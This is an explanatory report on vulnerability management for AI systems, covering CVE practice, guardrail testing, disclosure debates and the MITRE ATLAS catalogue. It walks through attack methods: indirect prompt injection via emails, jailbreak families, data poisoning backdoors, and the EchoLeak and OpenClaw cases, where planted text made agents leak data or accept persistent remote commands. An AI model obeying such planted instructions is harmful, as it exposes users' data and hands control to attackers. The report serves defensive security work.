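# Vulnerability management for AI systems: tracking new attacks, assessing AI libraries and testing guardrails

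## What vulnerability management is and what an AI system adds

Vulnerability management is the work of finding, ranking, fixing and re-checking security weaknesses in the systems an organisation runs. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's records or running a program on a server that isn't theirs. This work is ongoing because researchers and attackers keep finding flaws in software that people have used for years, and new versions introduce more.

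An organisation that runs an AI system has to do all of this and also track new attack techniques, assess flaws in the third-party software that loads, serves and connects models, and test its guardrails. Guardrails are the filters and checks around a model that block disallowed inputs, outputs or actions.

### The ordinary cycle

Vulnerability management is a repeating cycle in which a security team lists what it runs, detects known flaws in it, ranks them, repairs the worst first and checks that the repairs worked. The *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the cycle slightly differently. In its version, an organisation learns that a new flaw affects it, plans a response and carries it out. The last step includes checking later that nobody has uninstalled the patch or restarted a retired server.

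The inventory has to include individual packages and libraries, because most programs consist largely of other people's code. An SBOM (software bill of materials) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When someone reports a flaw in a library, a team with SBOMs can look up which of its programs contain that library.

Detection relies on CVEs. A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability in a product. CVE-2021-44228, for instance, is the flaw in the logging library Log4j that set off emergency patching across the industry in December 2021. Organisations called CNAs assign the identifiers, and many CNAs are software makers that number the flaws in their own products. The CVE record normally lists the affected versions, so a scanner can compare it with the inventory. Each CVE also maps to a CWE, an entry in a public list of types of weakness, which helps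 developers spot mistakes they keep making. A match doesn't always mean danger, because a product may include a flawed library but never call the flawed function. A VEX is the supplier's statement of whether a known vulnerability affects its product.

Security teams can use two scores, CVSS and EPSS, and a catalogue, KEV, to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. CVSS rates how severe a vulnerability is from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counting as critical, but gives little indication of how likely attackers are to exploit it. EPSS estimates the probability that they will do so in the next 30 days. KEV is the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. A team that uses all three may well repair a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.5 that appears in KEV before one with a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS estimate below one per cent.

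Repair usually means a patch, but NIST lists four responses to a flaw: accept the risk, mitigate it, transfer it (to an insurer, for example) or avoid it by removing the software. Only a patch, update or upgrade can eliminate the flaw completely without removing any of the software's functions, but AI systems often lack such a patch.

### The layers of an AI system

Customer service staff at Marlow, an imaginary freight company, use an AI assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up shipments, drafts replies and can issue refunds of up to £200.

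The model weights are at the bottom. They are the numbers that training produced, and they determine how the model turns input into output. Marlow downloaded its weights as a large file from a public repository. A serving engine, such as the open-source program vLLM, loads the weights and answers requests to the model. Marlow also sends its harder questions to two commercial models over the internet, so it runs a gateway, such as LiteLLM, to route each request to the right provider. The gateway holds the keys to all the providers, and anyone who breaks into it gets them.

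The agent framework sits above these. It assembles the model's input from Marlow's standing instructions (the system prompt), the clerk's request and any documents that seem relevant. If the model's reply contains a tool request, the framework runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is finished. The tools here are the mailbox, the shipment database and the refund function. The guardrails are a filter that screens incoming text, another that screens the draft reply, and a fixed rule that blocks any refund above £200 until a person approves it.

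The serving engine, the gateway and the agent framework are AI libraries, meaning third-party packages for training, loading, serving or connecting models. They are ordinary code, with version numbers and bugs. Guardrails are partly ordinary code too. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) treats each filter as a component that has its own dependencies and update schedule, and that an attacker could take over to let chosen requests through. The filter at Marlow can therefore fail either through a bug in its code or by classifying a harmful message as harmless.

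The weights fit the inventory least well. Marlow can record the file's name and checksum, but another organisation trained the model on data Marlow has never seen.

### Where four kinds of attack enter

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines it as an attack that works because untrusted text is joined to a prompt written by a more trusted party. The injection is direct when the user types the text and indirect when a third party plants it in something the system will fetch. At Marlow, indirect injection enters through a tool. A customer's email contains a line addressed to the assistant, the mailbox tool fetches the email, and the agent framework pastes it into the prompt. The model may then treat the line as an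 order to issue a refund, and the clerk using the assistant, who has done nothing wrong, may not notice.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its developer has forbidden. It is part of the user's own message and has to get past both the filters and the model's trained tendency to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe two families of jailbreaks. One exploits conflicts between the model's tendency to follow instructions and its safety training. The other puts a request into a form, such as an encoding or a rare language, that the model can interpret but its safety training never covered.

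Data poisoning affects a model's weights before Marlow downloads them. The attacker slips altered examples into the training data, for instance by buying expired web domains that a published dataset still points to, as Vassilev and colleagues describe. This can create a backdoor, so that a particular word or phrase changes the model's behaviour whenever it appears. Conventional scanners look for known flaws in code, so they won't find this.

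A malicious model file also enters at the weights layer, but it does its damage in the serving engine. Some file formats, most notably Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file, so the attacker's code runs on Marlow's server before the model answers any questions. Newer formats such as safetensors avoid this problem by storing only numbers and their labels. This is the most conventional of the four attacks, and a security team that knew nothing about language models would recognise it.

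### The three added duties

*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, turns these duties into requirements that an auditor can check. Its 247 control objectives, in 18 domains, extend the Alliance's older matrix for cloud computing. Organisations can assess themselves against the AI matrix or pay for an outside audit. It assigns work by role, and Marlow is an "application provider" because it builds an application on other people's models.

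The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (June 2026) covers the ordinary vulnerability management cycle in control TVM-03, which requires an organisation to have measures to detect vulnerabilities at least monthly in the assets it manages. The duties that AI systems add fall mainly under three other controls.

| Control | What the organisation must do | How often |
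|---|---|---|
| TVM-05, detection updates | Update detection tools, threat signatures and indicators of compromise | Weekly or more often |
| TVM-06, external libraries | Identify updates for applications that use third-party or open-source libraries | As its own policy provides |
| TVM-13, guardrails | Apply guardrails and evaluate them for changes in regulation and risk scenarios | Continuously |

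The weekly deadline in TVM-05 suits attacks that leave a fixed trace, such as a known malicious file or network address. A prompt injection can be worded in any number of ways, so a signature that matches one wording may miss another. TVM-04, on threat analysis, covers tracking new techniques more broadly but sets no weekly or monthly deadline. For this work, the Alliance suggests using frameworks such as ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques used against AI systems from the research organisation MITRE.

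TVM-06 covers finding updates but sets no deadline for installing them. Its wording also doesn't cover the possibility that an update is itself the attack, as in a supply-chain compromise, where someone plants malicious code in a component that others then install. The accompanying guidance calls for suppliers and customers to exchange SBOMs, which helps trace a bad component once somebody has identified it.

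TVM-13 is the loosest of the three, although it requires continuous work. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends filters on inputs and outputs, an emergency stop, a review team, a log of every adjustment and periodic audits. It sets no maximum attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal in a test) or false positive rate (the share of harmless requests that a guardrail wrongly blocks). Marlow could arguably meet the wording of TVM-13 with a diligent committee that never hired anyone to attack the assistant. TVM-11, which covers reporting and checking repairs, comes closer to a real test because its guidance calls for application providers to run security tests, including prompt-injection tests, after a fix.

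Official US guidance is less settled. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft released in December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI in defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. Comments closed in January 2026 and NIST held three working sessions in the spring. In November 2026 the profile was still a draft, and NIST's web page, which now calls it the *Cyber SI Profile*, listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The name changed after a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST (2026) also released a draft of the next edition of the catalogue of attacks on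 9 November, with a focus on agents, which are systems like Marlow's in which a model calls tools.

### Why a guardrail flaw is not like a code flaw

Suppose a tester finds a wording that gets past Marlow's filter and makes the assistant issue an unwarranted refund. Three things make this harder to manage than a bug in the gateway.

The first is that the result varies between runs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same email may succeed once and then fail fifty times. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who sends it 300 times has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one refund, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, provided the attempts are independent. Some code flaws are also intermittent, notably those that depend on the exact timing of two operations,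 but a programmer can find the faulty lines and correct them. Verifying a guardrail repair requires estimating how often the attack still succeeds, and a low rate takes many attempts to estimate.

A flaw in Marlow's assistant also has no affected version range. An advisory about a library can state that every version before 2.4 has the flaw, but the assistant's behaviour depends on the combination of weights, system prompt, filter, tools and randomness settings. Changing one sentence in the system prompt may introduce a flaw or remove one. The same flaw may also affect other products. Vassilev and colleagues note that some attacks developed on models with public weights also work on commercial models whose weights are secret. A conventional vulnerability record has no good place for this information, and people disagree about whether such flaws should get a CVE at all.

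Finally, there is often no complete fix. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many of the weaknesses of language model applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. They compare the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model takes in both as one stream of text. Marlow can retrain the model or tighten the filter, and either may lower the attack's success rate, but a tighter filter will also block some honest customers asking about refunds. A second model that monitors the first may fail on the same inputs.

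For these reasons, Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to consider building systems on the assumption that the model will misbehave if attackers can reach it. They wrote in March 2025, before any of today's leading models came out, so their finding that models remained "highly vulnerable" is poor evidence of how often attacks succeed now. But the shared channel is part of the design and remains even when models score better on tests. In NIST's terms, Marlow can only mitigate the risk, accept it, or avoid it by removing the refund tool.

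### Four views and four questions

Views differ on how much all this should change the way a security team works. One view is that very little should change, because AI systems are software, and inventories, patches and tight permissions deal with most of the danger. A second is that flaws in model behaviour need their own records and reporting channels, because the existing ones were built around products and versions. A third is that guardrails can stay effective if their owners keep attacking them and fixing what they find. A fourth is that nobody can patch a model's behaviour, so the safe course is to limit what the model can reach and do.

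The disagreement is partly about whether attackers get in through faults in AI libraries or through the behaviour of models. It is also about which library updates to install and how fast. Waiting leaves known holes open, but installing an update too soon may let in a compromised release. The value of continual testing depends on whether a guardrail test predicts what a determined attacker will achieve. All four views rest on an assumption about whether defenders notice and respond to new attacks in time.

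## The view that AI systems can be managed as ordinary software

People who hold this view think the existing cycle already suits AI systems, as long as security teams look for flaws in the right layer. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes models, makes this case in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It starts from the definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. A file of weights does nothing until a framework loads it and an application sends it input. NVIDIA therefore argues that the exploitable weaknesses are in that surrounding code, for example in how it manages sessions or loads files.

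NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends crafted queries through a web application and extracts a database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the application that passed the queries on. Similarly, a model that responds to a hostile prompt is performing inference as designed, and the application should have restricted access or detected the attack. This is a good argument for recording the flaw against the application, but it's weaker on repair, because the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over to prompts.

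### Two tests for a model CVE

NVIDIA applies two tests to any CVE proposed for a model. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether an identifier would help users of that model find and fix the problem, rather than only restate that all models are vulnerable to such attacks. NVIDIA thinks proposed CVEs nearly always fail both tests, and it goes through five kinds of attack to show why.

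In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries and learning from the answers, or recovers some of its weights from overly detailed output, such as the raw scores behind each word choice. The attack relies on the model's normal function of answering queries. Any model with unrestricted access can be copied this way, so a CVE for one of them would give its users no new information. The remedy is to limit the number of queries and the detail of the output.

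Data leakage is harder to reconcile with NVIDIA's position. An attacker may work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or get the model to reproduce text it has memorised. NVIDIA again holds that the model is behaving as expected and that the system around it needs the protection. But a model that outputs a customer's medical record has breached confidentiality, and another model trained on the same data might not reveal it. Differential privacy, one of the remedies NVIDIA suggests, also looks a lot like a fix to the model, because it usually adds noise during training and so produces different weights.

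Adversarial inputs include jailbreaks and stop signs altered so that an image classifier mistakes them for speed limit signs. NVIDIA holds that in these cases the model applied its parameters as trained, and the application failed to detect or limit the hostile input.

Malicious model files are the easiest case to manage as ordinary software. The vulnerability lies in the unsafe format and the framework that loads it, so any CVE belongs to the framework.

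NVIDIA makes one exception, for weights that someone has deliberately poisoned. The compromise is in one identifiable file, so a CVE identifier would tell users which file to delete. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checks on where data and models came from will often work better than a CVE.

### What the CVE rules allow

The CVE Program runs the identifier system, and its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, prohibit a CNA from deciding whether to assign a CVE solely by the type of technology. The examples include artificial intelligence and machine learning. A CNA therefore can't reject a report just because it concerns a model, and must assess whether the flaw meets the ordinary definition of a vulnerability.

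The rules include something close to NVIDIA's exception for poisoned weights. A CNA may treat a product as a vulnerability if someone has modified it to be malicious, but must never do so for general-purpose malicious code. If an attacker tampered with the reputable model that Marlow downloaded, the altered version could get a CVE, but a model that its maker built as an attack tool probably couldn't.

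Under another rule, which matters more for guardrails, CNAs should not count bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The Program clarified this rule in the August revision. It applies to all software, but it fits Marlow's email filter well. A new wording that the filter misjudges would normally not qualify for a CVE, but a bug that made the filter skip long emails would.

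More specific guidance has been slow to arrive. The CVE Program's AI Working Group dates from August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. That December, a board member warned that outside organisations might decide the scope of AI-related CVEs if the Program didn't (CVE Program, 2024). On 1 October 2025, the board discussed the group's draft playbook for organisations that release AI products (CVE Board, 2025). The draft covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files, and the group emphasised, like NVIDIA, that most issues arise in applications rather than in models. The board hadn't yet decided whether to issue the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and no final version appears to be public. The Program's later work on AI has mostly concerned the number of flaws that AI tools now find in other software, the subject of a forum it held in July (CVE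 Program, 2026).

### Prompt injection as a listed weakness

The CWE list already includes prompt injection as CWE-1427, which covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model can't distinguish from the developer's directives. Its parent entry is CWE-77, command injection, so the list groups prompt injection with older flaws in which a program runs its input as a command.

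CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the guidance for CWE-1427 in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The guidance warns that a different CWE may fit better when the root cause is a jailbreak, or when the product used third-party sources it should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. CIRCL listed 32 CVEs under CWE-1427 in early December 2026. At least one seems to be there by mistake, because it describes an unqualified library call in the IBM i operating system and has nothing to do with language models. Whoever assigned it probably meant CWE-427, the entry for unsafe search paths.

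Several of the others fit NVIDIA's argument. CVE-2024-3303, also among CIRCL's records, let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform for managing code. The record lists the affected versions and the releases that fixed the flaw. CVE-2026-78379 concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package of tools for agents. According to GCVE, another vulnerability database, a crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves code before it runs, and users should upgrade to version 0.8.5 or later. A security team can handle both flaws without knowing much about language models.

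In November 2026, Amazon published a CVE for Kiro Web, its hosted coding service. The attack works only when agents run certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon gave the affected period as a pair of dates and named the models in the free-text description. A scanner that reads only the product and version fields therefore can't detect that the choice of model matters, though an engineer who reads the description can.

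### EchoLeak from cause to fix

The best-known prompt injection CVE is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions to Copilot, worded like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with confidential material. Following the instructions, Copilot put some of that material into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then contacted the address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without anyone clicking anything.

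Microsoft had three defences against this, and all failed. A classifier that looks for prompt injection did not flag the email. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed one way of writing a link. The third defence, a list of sites that the interface may contact, included a Microsoft service that could forward the request to the attacker. The link filter and the list of sites are ordinary code and configuration, and Microsoft could correct the specific mistakes in them. The classifier's error is imperfect detection, which the CVE rules would normally exclude if it occurred alone.

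The security firm Aim Security built a working demonstration of the Copilot flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft, which assigns CVE identifiers for its own products, reserved CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April, finished a fix on its servers in May and published the record on 11 June. It reported no known attacks on customers, who didn't have to do anything. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 on CVSS, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes. The scores differ because Microsoft judged that the flaw could harm other components and slightly affect the integrity of data, and NVD judged that it did neither.

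EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, was identified, scored, fixed and disclosed through the usual channels, which supports the view that prompt injection needs no special machinery. Its CVE record is less useful to customers. The copy at GCVE (2025) has a dash for the affected version and a tag marking Copilot as an exclusively hosted service. Microsoft mapped the flaw to CWE-74, the broad entry for injection, so a search for CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, won't find it. In November 2026, a year and a half after the fix, its EPSS score still gave about a 7 per cent chance of exploitation within 30 days, higher than for 94 per cent of CVEs. A team that ranked its work by EPSS alone would put EchoLeak near the top of its list, even though it would have nothing to repair.

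In October 2025, after the fix, another Copilot flaw that could disclose information got the same score of 9.3, though this one was described as command injection (STAR Labs, *CVE-2025-59252*, 2025). The record is too brief to show whether the two flaws had a common cause.

### Building Marlow's inventory

To manage its assistant as ordinary software, Marlow first needs an SBOM that covers more than packages. HackerOne's *CTEM for AI Systems* recommends listing every model in use, including supplier-hosted ones, along with agents and the tools they can call, training pipelines, and every source of model input. HackerOne has a commercial interest, since it sells AI testing and runs programmes that pay researchers to find flaws, but the list is sensible. Marlow trains no models itself, so its inventory might look like this.

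| Part of the system | What Marlow records | What a scanner can match |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, LiteLLM, the agent framework and the packages they install | Name, source and exact version | Advisories for that package and version |
| Downloaded weights | Publisher, file format and checksum | Little, unless someone publishes the checksum of a bad file |
| Two commercial models | Provider, model name and date of last known change | Usually nothing |
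| Mailbox, shipment and refund tools | Package version, credentials held and permitted actions | Advisories for packaged tools, but not for Marlow's own code |
| Filters and system prompt | Version and date of each change | Advisories for the filter's code, but not for its misjudgements |

The GitLab flaw shows why matching needs exact version ranges. It affects versions from 16.0 to before 17.6.5, from 17.7 to before 17.7.4, and from 17.8 to before 17.8.2. Version 17.6.5 is therefore safe, but the higher-numbered 17.7.2 is not. If Marlow's agent framework used version 0.8.4 of Strands Agents Tools, the scanner would report CVE-2026-78379 and an engineer would install 0.8.5. When a scan returns many matches, engineers also have to decide which to fix first.

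### What matching misses

Suppose a programmer at Marlow copied a function from an agent framework into the company's own code. Most SBOM tools list installed packages, so the inventory would not show the function. The CVE rules require a single identifier for all products that share vulnerable code, but the identifier doesn't help if nobody remembers where the code came from.

Hosted services are a larger gap, since two of Marlow's three models run on other companies' servers. Under its CVE policy, OpenAI (2025) generally assigns identifiers for flaws in software it distributes and generally doesn't reserve them for server-side issues. This seems to conflict with the rule against deciding by type of technology, which also gives cloud services as an example, although "generally" allows exceptions. The customer usually has nothing to patch in such cases, but it may still want to know that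 its data was exposed for some months. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes one such flaw, Shadowleak, in which a crafted email could make ChatGPT's research agent send out data from the user's inbox. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so a customer's own monitoring might have recorded nothing.

Scanners also miss tools that nobody has listed. A Marlow clerk might connect the assistant to a personal calendar, or a team might start paying for an outside model with a company credit card. HackerOne assumes the existing list is incomplete and suggests reviewing cloud bills for spending on AI services and talking to engineers.

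Scanners can miss vulnerabilities even in listed products with published CVEs. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, by Expel, which sells security monitoring, tracks 50 CVEs associated with Anthropic's Claude products and reports that scanning technology covers only 44 per cent of them. This figure concerns one family of products, and coverage of others may be higher or lower.

Marlow's own assistant will never appear in the databases. Under the rules, CNAs should not assign CVEs to products that were never publicly available, and Marlow built its combination of prompt, filters and tools for its own staff.

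Supporters of the ordinary-software view can fairly answer that all of these gaps are old. Companies copied code, rented hosted software and lost track of what staff had installed long before they used language models. The gaps are reasons to keep a better inventory and ask suppliers for more information. But they affect more of Marlow's assistant than of its payroll system, because so much of the assistant is hosted elsewhere or made up of text and settings without a version number.

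### The dispute over Ray

Ray, an open-source framework for spreading AI work across many machines, is a harder case for this view. vLLM can use Ray to run a large model on several servers, so a company like Marlow might have Ray without having chosen it. CVE-2023-48022, published in November 2023, describes how anyone who could reach Ray's interface for submitting jobs could run code on the machines, because the interface didn't check who was submitting them.

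Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, considered the missing authentication a design decision, not a vulnerability. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) addressed five reports, including four for which it had already released fixes. Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run the code users give it and that its security boundary lies outside the cluster, so whoever operates the cluster has to keep strangers off the network. The company still saw some value in authentication as an extra layer and planned to add it. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* marks the record as disputed and gives Anyscale's position that the report is "irrelevant" because the documentation tells users to run Ray only in a strictly controlled network.

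This position is defensible, since plenty of software assumes a private network, and someone who puts it on the open internet has misconfigured it. But attackers looked for installations whose operators had ignored the documentation. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* describes a campaign that ran from September 2023, before the CVE was public, to March 2024 and targeted education, cryptocurrency and biopharma organisations, among others. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025) reports a second campaign that turned Ray clusters into a self-spreading botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Their firm, Oligo Security, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first discovery, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*. Not all of these servers were necessarily compromised,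 and Oligo sells protection against such attacks. However, *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026) reports that by January 2026 another security company, TXOne Networks, had also found established botnet families using the flaw.

The flaw is ordinary, and so is the remedy, which is to keep the interface off the internet. In that respect, the Ray case supports NVIDIA's view. But version matching would have been a poor way to find the flaw. *CVE-2023-48022*, its entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected. A scanner that relied on this list would not flag a server running 2.40. Yet the vendor's note in CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2023-48022* (2023) explains that Ray offered token authentication only from version 2.52.0, and only as an option. A team that also checked which of its services outsiders could reach would have found the problem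 in any version.

The current CVE rules wouldn't clearly settle the dispute either. Under them, CNAs should treat default settings that allow direct exploitation as vulnerabilities, but may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. Ray's default arguably fits both descriptions. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a trial that would let AI labs assign CVEs to flaws they find in other suppliers' products, is closer to Anyscale's position. Under the pilot, labs should not assign a CVE when the flaw is reachable only in an installation that the supplier doesn't support. A lab that discovered the Ray flaw today might therefore be unable to assign it a CVE, even though attackers are already exploiting it.

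### When the scan comes back clean

HackerOne objects that a vulnerability scanner will nearly always report an AI system as safe, because the flaws that matter most, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, have no CVEs. This is wrong about prompt injection, since the GitLab and EchoLeak flaws both have CVE records. But the objection holds in a narrower form, because comparing version numbers cannot reveal whether Marlow's assistant will obey an instruction in a customer's email.

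Supporters of this view reply that version scanners have never tested how software behaves. If a mistake in Marlow's customer website let one shipper open another's invoices, no vulnerability database would list it, and Marlow would rely on code reviewers and hired testers to find it. The same people can test the assistant by attacking it. HackerOne also complains that CVSS gives a jailbreak the same score in a public chatbot as in an internal tool with ten users, but CVSS base scores leave out such differences for all software, so security teams add their own context. HackerOne itself concludes that AI needs no new framework. It wants the existing cycle to use different tests and to send findings to the engineers who work on the model, noting which input succeeded and which guardrail failed.

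That deals with flaws in Marlow's own assistant, which only Marlow needs to know about. It works less well for a jailbreak of one of the commercial models that would also work against the provider's other customers. NVIDIA holds the application responsible for failing to detect the input. But the CVE rules normally exclude ways to get around imperfect detection, and OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the scope of its policy and asks people to report them through other channels. Marlow's tester could tell the provider, but other companies would not learn about the jailbreak from a CVE.

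NVIDIA would answer that little is lost, because every model can be jailbroken and another entry would only add noise. That is a convincing reason not to record the general fact that jailbreaks exist, but it is less convincing for a particular technique that works on three named models and that their developers could train against. Supporters of separate AI catalogues want to record this sort of information.

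## The view that AI flaws need their own records and reporting channels

People who hold this second view want separate records for flaws in model behaviour, and reporting channels designed for those flaws. They are concerned about cases such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. Such a jailbreak normally gets no CVE, and a researcher has no standard way to report it to every affected developer.

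### Why model flaws are hard to report

The argument predates today's AI agents. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) proposed a process for machine learning modelled on the software industry's coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and the supplier gets time to fix it before it is made public. The paper argued for a parallel process because a claim about a model has to be statistically valid, and because many serious problems, such as bias against a group of users, fall outside the definition of a security vulnerability.

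Their example is a spam filter. One missed junk email is not a flaw, because everyone expects the filter to make some mistakes. Even thousands of missed emails may need only an update to the training data. But a simple method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. Somebody has to judge the cases in between. A supplier can reject a valid report by claiming that the system is working within its normal error rate, which outsiders can't check. Cattell and Ghosh therefore wanted a formal process for deciding which reports are valid. They suggested that suppliers use model cards, the documents that describe a model's purpose and performance, to state in advance what the model should do.

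Two early cases show how unevenly the existing system treated such flaws. The security firm Skylight Cyber found a way around Cylance's malware detector, and the finding received a public note from the coordination centre CERT but no CVE. Proofpoint's email filter did get one, CVE-2019-20634, because it returned exact scores to senders, which made the model much easier to copy. Proofpoint responded by returning less information. The Proofpoint case fits NVIDIA's argument that the fault lies in the surrounding application, but the Cylance bypass exploited how the model itself classified files.

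Users of hosted models can't see which version they are using. Cattell and Ghosh point out that once the developer has changed the model, outsiders can't reproduce a flaw found in the earlier version.

### A standard report and protection for the sender

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea further for general-purpose AI systems. It proposes a standard flaw report, legal protection for researchers who submit one, and a shared channel that would pass each report to every affected developer.

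Suppose a tester at Marlow finds a jailbreak that works on one of its commercial models in 12 attempts out of 200, a success rate of 6 per cent (with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3.5 to 10 per cent). If the tester sends only the wording, and an engineer at the developer tries it 20 times, there is a 29 per cent chance (0.94²⁰) that it never works and the engineer closes the report. A standard form would therefore include the number of attempts and successes, the model's name, the date, the settings, the rule that the output broke, and any other models on which the tester tried the same wording.

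The tester has a reason not to send it, though. Developers' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so whoever reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a breach. The company could close the tester's account or, in the United States, perhaps sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take either step against people who test in good faith and follow published rules. The promise binds only the company that makes it. Cattell and Ghosh recount software researchers' long legal and political fight for similar protection.

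The shared channel would go further than OpenAI's existing channels for jailbreak reports, which don't by themselves warn other developers.

### How ATLAS records an attack

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue avoids the problem of affected versions by recording methods of attack instead of faulty products. It has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as getting in or stealing credentials. A technique is a way of achieving it, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A mitigation makes a technique harder to use. A case study describes one attack step by step and links the steps to techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 16 tactics, of which 14 come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI.

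Since September 2025, techniques have also carried a maturity label, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) define as the level of evidence behind a technique's use:

- Feasible: it has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

In spring 2026 the catalogue's website added a filter for these labels (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). A small team like Marlow's could start with the realized techniques and leave the feasible ones for later. But a technique moves up to "realized" only if somebody notices an attack and makes it public, so the label is likely to lag behind what attackers do.

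The catalogue has grown quickly. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. By August 2026, according to the training company EC-Council, it had 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, in which case the comparable total for version 5.0.0 is 112.

Some entries describe attacks that could never have had a CVE. The operators of the SesameOp backdoor, for instance, sent it commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, so the traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI service. They used the API much as any customer would, without exploiting a defect that a CVE could identify. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, contributed the case study and says it inspired a new technique covering this kind of misuse.

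### From the OpenClaw incidents to catalogue entries

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act across its user's systems without continuous human oversight. People extend it with add-ons called "skills", which others write and share. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four incidents from about the previous two weeks, all of which researchers had discovered or demonstrated.

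| Date in 2026 | What the researchers showed | ATLAS case study | CVE cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of control interfaces were open to the internet, exposing credentials for connected applications | AML.CS0048 | None |
| 26 January | A poisoned skill in a public registry could run code on a user's machine | AML.CS0049 | None |
| 1 February | One click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the host computer | AML.CS0050 | CVE-2026-25253 |
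| 3 February | A web page could turn the agent into a remotely controlled implant | AML.CS0051 | None |

In the last of these, the security firm HiddenLayer built a web page with text that imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to control its model. The model treated the text as a genuine instruction and called a tool that runs commands. The resulting script added further instructions to the agent's future system prompts, which let an attacker keep sending it commands from a remote server.

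To catalogue this, an analyst breaks the attack into steps and matches each to a technique. The text on the page is an indirect prompt injection, and the model's call to the tool is "AI agent tool invocation". The planted instructions serve the tactic of persistence, which means keeping access to a compromised system. The complete case study has 18 steps and mentions 17 techniques but no CVE, according to PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, an unofficial copy of the record.

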